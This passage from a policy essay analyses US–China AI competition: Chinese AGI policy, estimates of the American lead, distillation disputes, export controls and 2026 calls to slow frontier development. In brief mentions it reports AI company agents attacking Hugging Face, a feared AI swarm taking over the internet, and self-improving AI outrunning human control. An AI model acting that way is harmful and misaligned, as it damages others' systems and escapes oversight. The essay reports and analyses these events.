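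In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, specialists drew opposite conclusions from the speech. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China thinks it can win through adoption instead of racing to AGI. She pointed out that after ChatGPT appeared, Beijing worked to improve access to compute and data across the country rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the speech as "game on for AI supremacy". He thinks Chinese leaders increasingly believe that America wants AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage over China.

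Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, works on computer vision and pattern recognition, not on the kinds of AI that are now booming. But the Politburo had not always been silent about AGI. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, it called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI.

The government's main AI policy is "AI Plus". The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets out how China should use AI in science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70% of users to have new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, but does not specify which users it counts. It also aims for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy by 2035.

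These targets may be less ambitious than they sound. Smart devices include phones, computers and cars, and Chinese consumers buy well over 250 million phones a year, so ordinary replacement could raise the figure a lot without changing how any factory works. Getting factories to adopt AI is a harder test. In late 2026, an industry ministry official said that over 30% of China's larger manufacturers used AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The ministry had already given "over 30%" for large and medium-sized companies in July, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Neither figure shows whether a company uses AI to run its production line or to write its emails.

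AI Plus also supports some frontier research, including new model architectures and very large computing clusters. A country would need these for AGI but not for putting chatbots in hospitals. The South China Morning Post noted that the policy stops short of pursuing AGI but suggests ambitions well beyond immediate applications.

### Half a sentence on AGI

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Yet Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concluded that Beijing was prioritizing practical uses over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

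The plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, and says that China should "explore" ways to develop AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* objects that the Chinese phrase has been in AI plans since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose AI", meaning a system that works in many fields but need not match the best humans in any of them. Another replies that a five-year plan carries more weight than the earlier AI plans because its priorities usually affect who gets promoted.

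China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, but its wording may suggest that chips are a higher priority. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China promised "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other fields. In Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation, these are "unconventional measures" and apply to chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other industries in which China depends on other countries. China is only to "explore" AGI. The translation also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" as a goal, but under brain science, next to the treatment of brain diseases.

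Adoption also has a military aim. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the plan prioritises making the Chinese armed forces capable of "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and autonomous weapons. A country could therefore ignore AGI and still be trying to use AI to win a war over Taiwan.

### What Chinese companies say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. He thought it might take two, five or ten years but would happen in his lifetime. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money.

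Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, went further. He told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first aim in AI. In September he said that AGI was certain to arrive but was only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. The last stage resembles the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965.

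Wu had a commercial reason to talk this way, since Alibaba sells the computing that such AI would need, and its shares jumped after the September speech. American executives have the same reason. But Alibaba also went beyond talk by promising to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

This is still modest by American standards. Alibaba's promise comes to about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. State money is harder to count. The state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but this is finance for the whole supply chain, and outsiders don't know how much will go to frontier models.

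The line between the state and companies is also blurred. Zhu Songchun directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, an AGI research institute that the city government helped set up in 2020. He also sits on a national political advisory body, and in People's Daily's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) he appears as the host of a programme promoting AI Plus. The Chinese government clearly does not object to people building AGI, but that is different from organising a national effort to build it first.

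### The two action plans of July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Three days later, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai.

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | American dominance in AI | International cooperation on AI, with a larger role for developing countries |
| Main means | Less regulation, faster permits for data centres and power plants, exports of American chips and models to allies | Shared infrastructure and technical standards, open-source models, training for poorer countries |
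| International bodies | Resist Chinese influence in them | Make the United Nations the main channel |
| The other country | Tighten export controls on China and test Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda | Does not name the United States |

Premier Li Qiang, who opened the Shanghai conference, also avoided naming the United States but warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. The organization would give China a leading role in setting rules for AI and would appeal to countries whose chip supply Washington had recently tried to ration.

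The contrast between the two plans exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because the American plan is mainly a domestic strategy and the Chinese one was written for foreigners. Chorzempa more fairly compared the American plan with China's Five-Year Plan and found "striking similarities". Both governments want to speed up AI development and adoption, and both favour open-source models. The Five-Year Plan also uses military language, with calls to "storm heavily fortified positions". Chorzempa thinks the countries differ most over the role of the state, because America wants it to get out of the way and China wants it to do more.

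The American plan does not make AGI a goal either, and it names slow adoption by large organisations as a major obstacle. Anyone who treats China's official documents as proof that China is not racing to AGI should conclude the same about the United States.

### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the two states are not in such a race. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

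Some of those companies profit from the story. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America in the race with China. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. But a claim can be true even if it benefits those who make it, and American officials seem to have believed this one. Journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reported that Biden's senior officials said privately that every move was meant to stop China from getting there first.

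The other reading is that Beijing wants to reach the frontier of AI but keeps quiet about it. It would have good reason to be quiet, because announcing a national AGI project would strengthen the Americans who want tighter chip controls. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests they consider the researchers' knowledge valuable. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, takes a middle position in DigiChina's 2025 forum. She thinks Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is economically useful and reasonably safe.

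Official documents cannot settle whether China is secretly racing to build AGI, because the government would probably publish nearly the same documents either way. Suppose a government that was not racing would leave AGI out of a speech 95% of the time, and one that was secretly racing would do so 80% of the time. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should be only 54% confident that the government is not racing after reading a speech that omits AGI.

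A government's sacrifices are better evidence of its aims. When Washington offered H200 chips, Beijing kept most of them out to protect Chinese chipmakers. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a government that was not racing had a 50% chance of doing this and a racing government had a 10% chance, the refusal alone would raise the probability that China was not racing from 50% to 83%. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within three years would be very unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong. One that expected AGI in fifteen years might, since it would have time to build its own chip industry first.

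Several future actions would point towards a race:

- The government takes scarce chips away from ordinary users and gives them to one or two laboratories for enormous training runs.
- It orders companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models.
- It moves leading researchers into secret or military projects.
- It starts accepting every foreign chip it can get.

None of these has clearly happened. The Five-Year Plan does call for pooling computing power across the country, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina's 2026 forum that the purpose is to use idle data centres and stop local governments from building pointless ones.

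Her explanation also suggests that China's preference for adoption may be partly forced on it. A country short of chips has to get more out of the ones it has, and it cannot sensibly promise to win by building the largest model. If so, Beijing might become more interested in AGI as Chinese chips improve. On present evidence, Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with their government's approval, but the government is not organising a race. American policy could change that, because the Chinese fears Triolo describes are the kind a security dilemma would produce.

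### Ding's theory of diffusion

Even if China is not racing to AGI, it could overtake the United States by using AI more widely. In the letter the Lowy Institute excerpted in January 2026, Dan Wang writes that there is "no race with a clear end point". He prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which includes good models and enough electricity, factories and companies that know how to use those models. If the United States lacks these, he warns, China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

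Sam Roggeveen, who introduces the letter, adds that being first to the atomic bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that how much coming second, third or fourth mattered in the Cold War is less clear. The race metaphor therefore fits best if AI is a greater weapon than the bomb and the two countries are already in a struggle for survival.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the fullest argument for the importance of adoption in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the largest gains from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, go to the country that spreads it most widely, even if another country invented it or makes the best version. General-purpose technologies keep improving, and nearly every industry can use them, but they take decades to spread because companies have to reorganise their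 work and train their staff. Ding opposes the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

Suppose one country's AI raises the output of companies that use it by 30%, but only a fifth of the economy uses it. National output rises by 6%. A second country has worse AI, which raises output by 20%, but three fifths of its economy uses it, so its national output rises by 12%.

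In Ding's theory, how fast a country adopts a technology depends mainly on how many of its people have the right skills. A few brilliant scientists can invent a technology, but fitting it to thousands of different workplaces takes many ordinary engineers.

### The United States and Germany, 1870–1914

The second industrial revolution is Ding's best case for comparison with today. Germany had the world's leading chemical industry, and by 1914 it made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. It also had better university science than the United States. If power went to the country that dominated the most advanced industry, Germany should have become the leading power.

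American companies were better at spreading machine tools and the method of making interchangeable parts. Gunmakers developed the method, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted it. American colleges, many of them founded with federal land grants after 1862, trained large numbers of practical mechanical engineers. Engineers also agreed on standard screw threads, so a bolt from one factory would fit a nut from another.

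The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated the results:

| | Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | Share, 1913 | Manufacturing per person, 1880 (Britain in 1900 = 100) | Per person, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 13.6% | 87 | 115 |
| United States | 14.7% | 32.0% | 38 | 126 |
| Germany | 8.5% | 14.8% | 25 | 85 |

By 1913 the United States had more than twice Germany's share of world manufacturing, as Ding's theory predicts. But manufacturing per person grew about 3.3-fold in the United States and 3.4-fold in Germany, so much of the American gain in share came from a faster-growing population. Ding can answer that his theory concerns the whole economy, where the United States pulled ahead. Angus Maddison estimates that American income per person was about a third higher than Germany's in 1870 and 45% higher in 1913. Abundant land and minerals and a huge home market may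 explain part of this difference.

German chemistry also mattered a great deal once war began. The British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives, and it might have run out of ammunition early in the war if its chemists had not recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Leading in one industry kept Germany fighting but was not enough to defeat a coalition with far more industry, which the United States eventually joined.

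### Is China good at diffusion?

If Ding is right, China has picked the right strategy but may not be good at carrying it out. Ding argued in 2023 that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Schaefer cites figures from a Chinese state think tank that put cloud computing use at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States. Companies that don't use the cloud have more trouble adopting AI, because they have to buy and run their own chips, which are scarce.

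Ben Murphy of Georgetown University points out in the same forum that Chinese universities and state institutes make many discoveries that companies never turn into products. He takes the Five-Year Plan's repeated calls to fix this as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse. Arcesati likewise warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that embracing AI this enthusiastically does not guarantee success.

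China does better in other ways. Robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones, although American companies started testing them years earlier. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, attributes this to how quickly Chinese authorities change the rules when they consider an industry strategic. Chinese models are also spreading abroad. China's industry ministry reports more than 10 billion downloads by July 2026. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) argues that low prices give China an advantage in developing countries. He expects Chinese companies to stay only months behind the frontier, too close for either country to gain lasting dominance.

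### When invention would matter more

Diffusion theory fits past technologies well. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity did not rise much until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. The theory may fit AGI less well, because AGI might do the rebuilding itself. Ding identifies a shortage of skilled people as the main bottleneck, and AGI could by definition do their cognitive work. It could write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, redesign the production line and teach the staff.

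That would remove some bottlenecks and leave others. Suppose a technology takes 20 years to spread, with 12 years of planning, programming and training followed by eight years of construction, legal changes and winning over reluctant customers. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the total falls to 9.2 years. To get it below two years, AI would also have to cut the eight years to less than one.

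The first-mover claim depends on how long adoption takes compared with the leader's head start. If adoption takes nine years and the follower is one year behind, the follower gets the technology when the leader is only about a ninth of the way through adopting it, so the country that adopts faster will probably win. If adoption takes six months with the same lead, the leader finishes before the follower starts, and being first matters much more. Robots that could build factories and more robots would speed up adoption. Laws and public distrust would slow it, unless a government were frightened enough to override them.

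A lead in AI could also become dangerous without the technology spreading through the economy. An intelligence explosion might take place inside a few data centres, and a military hacking unit could use the resulting AI before most companies had adopted it. Ding's theory is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a country would quickly outgrow the rest of the world, but a much weaker objection to the idea of a sudden military breakthrough.

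## 2025–2026: How large the American lead is

A sudden breakthrough in AI would help the United States only if China needed a long time to copy it. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt thought the United States was probably two or three years ahead. A year later, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that the gap was three to six months and shrinking. The main reason for the change was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025.

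### DeepSeek's R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but kept the model's raw reasoning and training method secret. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a hard American mathematics exam, against 79.2% for o1.

DeepSeek also published the model's weights and outlined how it made them. It first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek began R1 by training the underlying model to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning. Next it trained the model on selected good outputs and on material unrelated to reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning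 to make R1 helpful and harmless.

DeepSeek said that training V3, the model underlying R1, took only 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. It later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the price of buying the chips, so they understate what it would cost to start a company like DeepSeek. But Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

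R1 weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's forecast that secret algorithms would soon give American companies a huge advantage. Chinese developers had taken only about four months to imitate the most important new algorithm of 2024. The valuable secret may have been that the method worked at all, as with the atomic bomb, which Hiroshima showed was possible.

However, R1 probably made China look closer than it was. It appeared just after the Americans had found a new method, when the first gains were easy for everyone to make. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, R1 was less than 2 points behind OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later. OpenAI had a somewhat better model than o3-mini by then, so the true gap was a little larger. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 was more than 9 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

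### Measuring the lag

Most researchers measure the lead by estimating how long before a new Chinese model's release an American model was equally good. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimated each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together, assuming that a model's chance of success on a task depends on the difference between the two.

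*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking, which the institute tests with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The newest general scores come from an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

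| Date | Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, Capabilities Index | 7 months behind on average, range 4–14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine benchmarks | About 8 months behind |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, Capabilities Index | 4 months behind on average, or 8 points |
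| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months behind |
| July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 and the best American models, simulated attack in 32 steps | Step 17 on average, against 28.5 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months behind |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 47 points, against 65 |

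The best open-weight models, which anybody can download, are Chinese, so people use their lag behind the best American models as a rough measure of how far China is behind. But a Chinese company may have a better model that it hasn't released.

Most observers give similar figures for the lead. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally say it is around six months. Both figures are far below the two years Aschenbrenner wanted.

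### Why the answers differ

The estimated size of the lead depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On those DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models two months older. On CAISI's benchmarks, it looked about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and kept some of them private, so its estimate is probably more accurate.

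Old benchmarks also hide differences because all the models do well on them. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 97% against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% against 78% on a private programming test, and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles. In CAISI's overall estimate, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

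A lag in months can also understate how far ahead the best model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model released only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points above both on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models found a gap of 8 points, about what OpenAI gained between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That gap is four months if measured from when a model first reached the lower score, but about eight months if measured by how long OpenAI took to gain the same number of points. None of these measures includes unreleased models.

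Comparing chips suggests a much longer lead. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. Under the earlier assumption of a threefold yearly gain from software, a ratio of seven to one would equal a lead of about 21 months, more than twice the measured lag. The Chinese share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in third countries, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

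Other resources are a weaker guide to the lead than people often assume. Zilan Qian of the research group GovAI complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep finding reasons to think China is about to win. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and more electricity cannot make up for a lack of chips.

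Measuring the lead by what people use the models for gives another answer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. By this standard, China was further behind in January 2025 than the benchmarks suggested and has since come closer, even though its lag in months has hardly changed.

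Price also matters to users. AISI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. But Opus was an expensive model, so this comparison overstates DeepSeek's price advantage. CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. The analyst Kyle Chan told Congress that China cares more about efficiency, adoption and robots than about the frontier. A six-month lag might matter little for those goals.

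### How a lead leaks

A leader can lose its advantage through publication, distillation, theft and hiring.

DeepSeek's paper helped American companies as well as Chinese ones, and an American company shows its rivals what is possible merely by selling a model with a new ability. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private, which would reduce what American companies can learn from them.

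Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, is the most disputed channel. Companies routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's in breach of its terms of service. In April 2026 Helen Toner told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such campaigns by Chinese companies. In the most detailed accusation Toner (2026) describes, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. That is only about 670 exchanges per account on average, which helps explain why these campaigns are hard to detect.

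The American government has taken up the accusation. By mid-May 2026 the White House had published a memo on distillation attacks. According to Chris McGuire, in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named Anthropic's models as the source, according to The Decoder.

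*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy called the allegations "entirely unfounded". Several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that it had not copied reasoning from OpenAI's models, though it had trained on web pages that may contain some of those models' output. Outsiders cannot easily judge the allegations, because the American companies hold the logs and compete with the companies they accuse. Still, the volume of traffic the American companies report is hard to explain as ordinary use.

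Distillation probably shortens the American lead a lot but cannot end it, because a model trained mainly on another model's answers can only be trained after those answers exist. According to Heffernan, IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to extend its lead, estimates the lead at 6.5 months now and about 13 months without distillation. Defences against distillation are also improving. Anthropic described stronger ones in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide the reasoning that rivals would most like to copy.

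Stealing an American model's weights would give China the whole model, which distillation cannot do. Nobody has publicly shown that China has stolen the weights of an American frontier model. But spies and employees can take other secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China.

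Hiring mostly favours the United States. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin whom one study found at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for trying out new ideas. Some prominent researchers have left, including Moonshot's founder and Tencent's chief AI scientist, who both returned to China from America and are often cited as evidence of a brain drain. The high retention rate is not entirely reassuring, since a single researcher who moves can take an important idea with them.

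### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, uses two scenarios to argue that China would fall further behind if it could no longer rent chips abroad or distil American models. In the first, Washington tightens its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, shuts China out of foreign data centres and punishes distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, Washington leaves these gaps open and China stays a few months behind, which is close enough for it to gain the advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

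The paper describes a continuing contest and rejects the word "race" because that word suggests a finishing line. It does not claim that anyone will win outright. It still expects AI to alter the military balance, and it argues that a long lead would reduce the pressure on companies to skip safety tests and make China more willing to negotiate.

The figure of 12 to 24 months is plausible but optimistic. IFP's estimate of 13 months without distillation is near the bottom of that range. Anthropic cites a study that expects America to have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if controls tighten. At a threefold yearly gain from software, that advantage would be worth 26 months, slightly above the top of the range. Both calculations assume that the controls work and that China finds no substitute. Anthropic also dismisses the worry that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive,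 on the grounds that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute. R1 is at least a partial counterexample, although Anthropic would reply that DeepSeek had help.

Anthropic would gain commercially from almost everything it recommends. Chinese companies sell cheaper substitutes for its products, and less compute or less distillation would make those substitutes worse. Promoting American AI abroad would bring Anthropic customers. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic's commercial interest does not make its argument wrong, and restricting sales to China also costs it revenue. But the parts of the argument that CAISI or Epoch AI have measured deserve more weight than the forecasts.

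The autumn of 2026 was a partial test, because Washington restricted foreign rentals just after Anthropic had improved its defences. Zhipu, which develops GLM, has reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. Tom's Hardware projects that the gap could grow to nine months, but this is still a guess, and nine months would be below Anthropic's range.

### Closing the door

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed how a government might guard such a lead. The company gave the model only to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and this let defenders use it first. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared his country to someone still sharpening swords while the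 other side sets up a machine gun.

The government went much further two months later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

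The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. For those 18 days the US government had treated a commercial product much like a weapon, without owning the company or running an AGI project of the sort Aschenbrenner predicted. The order made no exception for allies, and American customers also lost access to the models.

### Does the lead compound?

Anthropic says in its paper that the lead grows by itself, because more chips allow more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help to build their successors. If that is right, all these estimates will soon be out of date.

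A steady lag in months does not refute this, because a follower can stay 12 months behind while the leader becomes far more capable, as in the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up. The gap in capability is a better test. It barely changed on the Capabilities Index, where open-weight models were about 7 points behind when Epoch AI measured them in October 2025 and 8 points behind in the first months of 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap grew from 9 points in June to 18 in November, but the company revised its tests in between, and some of the new ones lowered Chinese scores. Neither index measures how much research a model can do, which is what would have to compound.

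The follower can also use AI to improve AI. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, a claim the think tank CNAS notes with some alarm. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models as tools for their own AI research. A company that sells its best research assistant to the public speeds up its rivals' research as well as its own. To make its lead compound, it would have to withhold that model, as Anthropic did from most customers with Mythos Preview, and give up the revenue that would fund the next one.

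Chips are harder to share. A Chinese laboratory that obtained the best American model but had a seventh of the chips could run only about a seventh as many copies of it. The ratio is also changing, whereas a fixed ratio would add to the American lead without making it grow over time. Epoch AI estimates that the American share of the world's new AI computing power was 60–63% each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. So far, the evidence that the lead will compound comes from data on chips rather than on models.

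## 2026: Proposals to slow down, and the objection that China would not

A country six or seven months ahead could spend some of that lead making its AI safer, as Aschenbrenner proposed. In the summer of 2026, many of the people building American AI began to argue that the world should at least have the option of slowing down.

### The letter and the essays

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the text. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They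 did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after his company's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta signed as individuals, including Anca Dragan, who leads DeepMind's safety and alignment work, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. By one count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter played down the danger of extinction. thezvi replied that it was deliberately vague, which let people with different fears sign it.

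Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, starting now. AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, he wrote, and progress had become drastically faster. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

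1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law may forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to whether each side is complying.

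Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the third step has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The level below a full pause is a speed limit on self-improving AI.

Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the essay the same day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had come out against slowing down.

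In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would set the pace of frontier development and require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Washington and Beijing respond

Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that some members of Congress were already calling for new rules in September. But on 13 September President Trump said that America was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins AI wins. The next day he called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Later that month he again refused to put on the "brakes".

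China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun: "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". He said all parties should work together on AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

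Guo objected to the essay's treatment of China but did not reject international limits on AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. Beijing could easily see this as an offer to slow down together once America had secured its lead.

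### Would China catch up?

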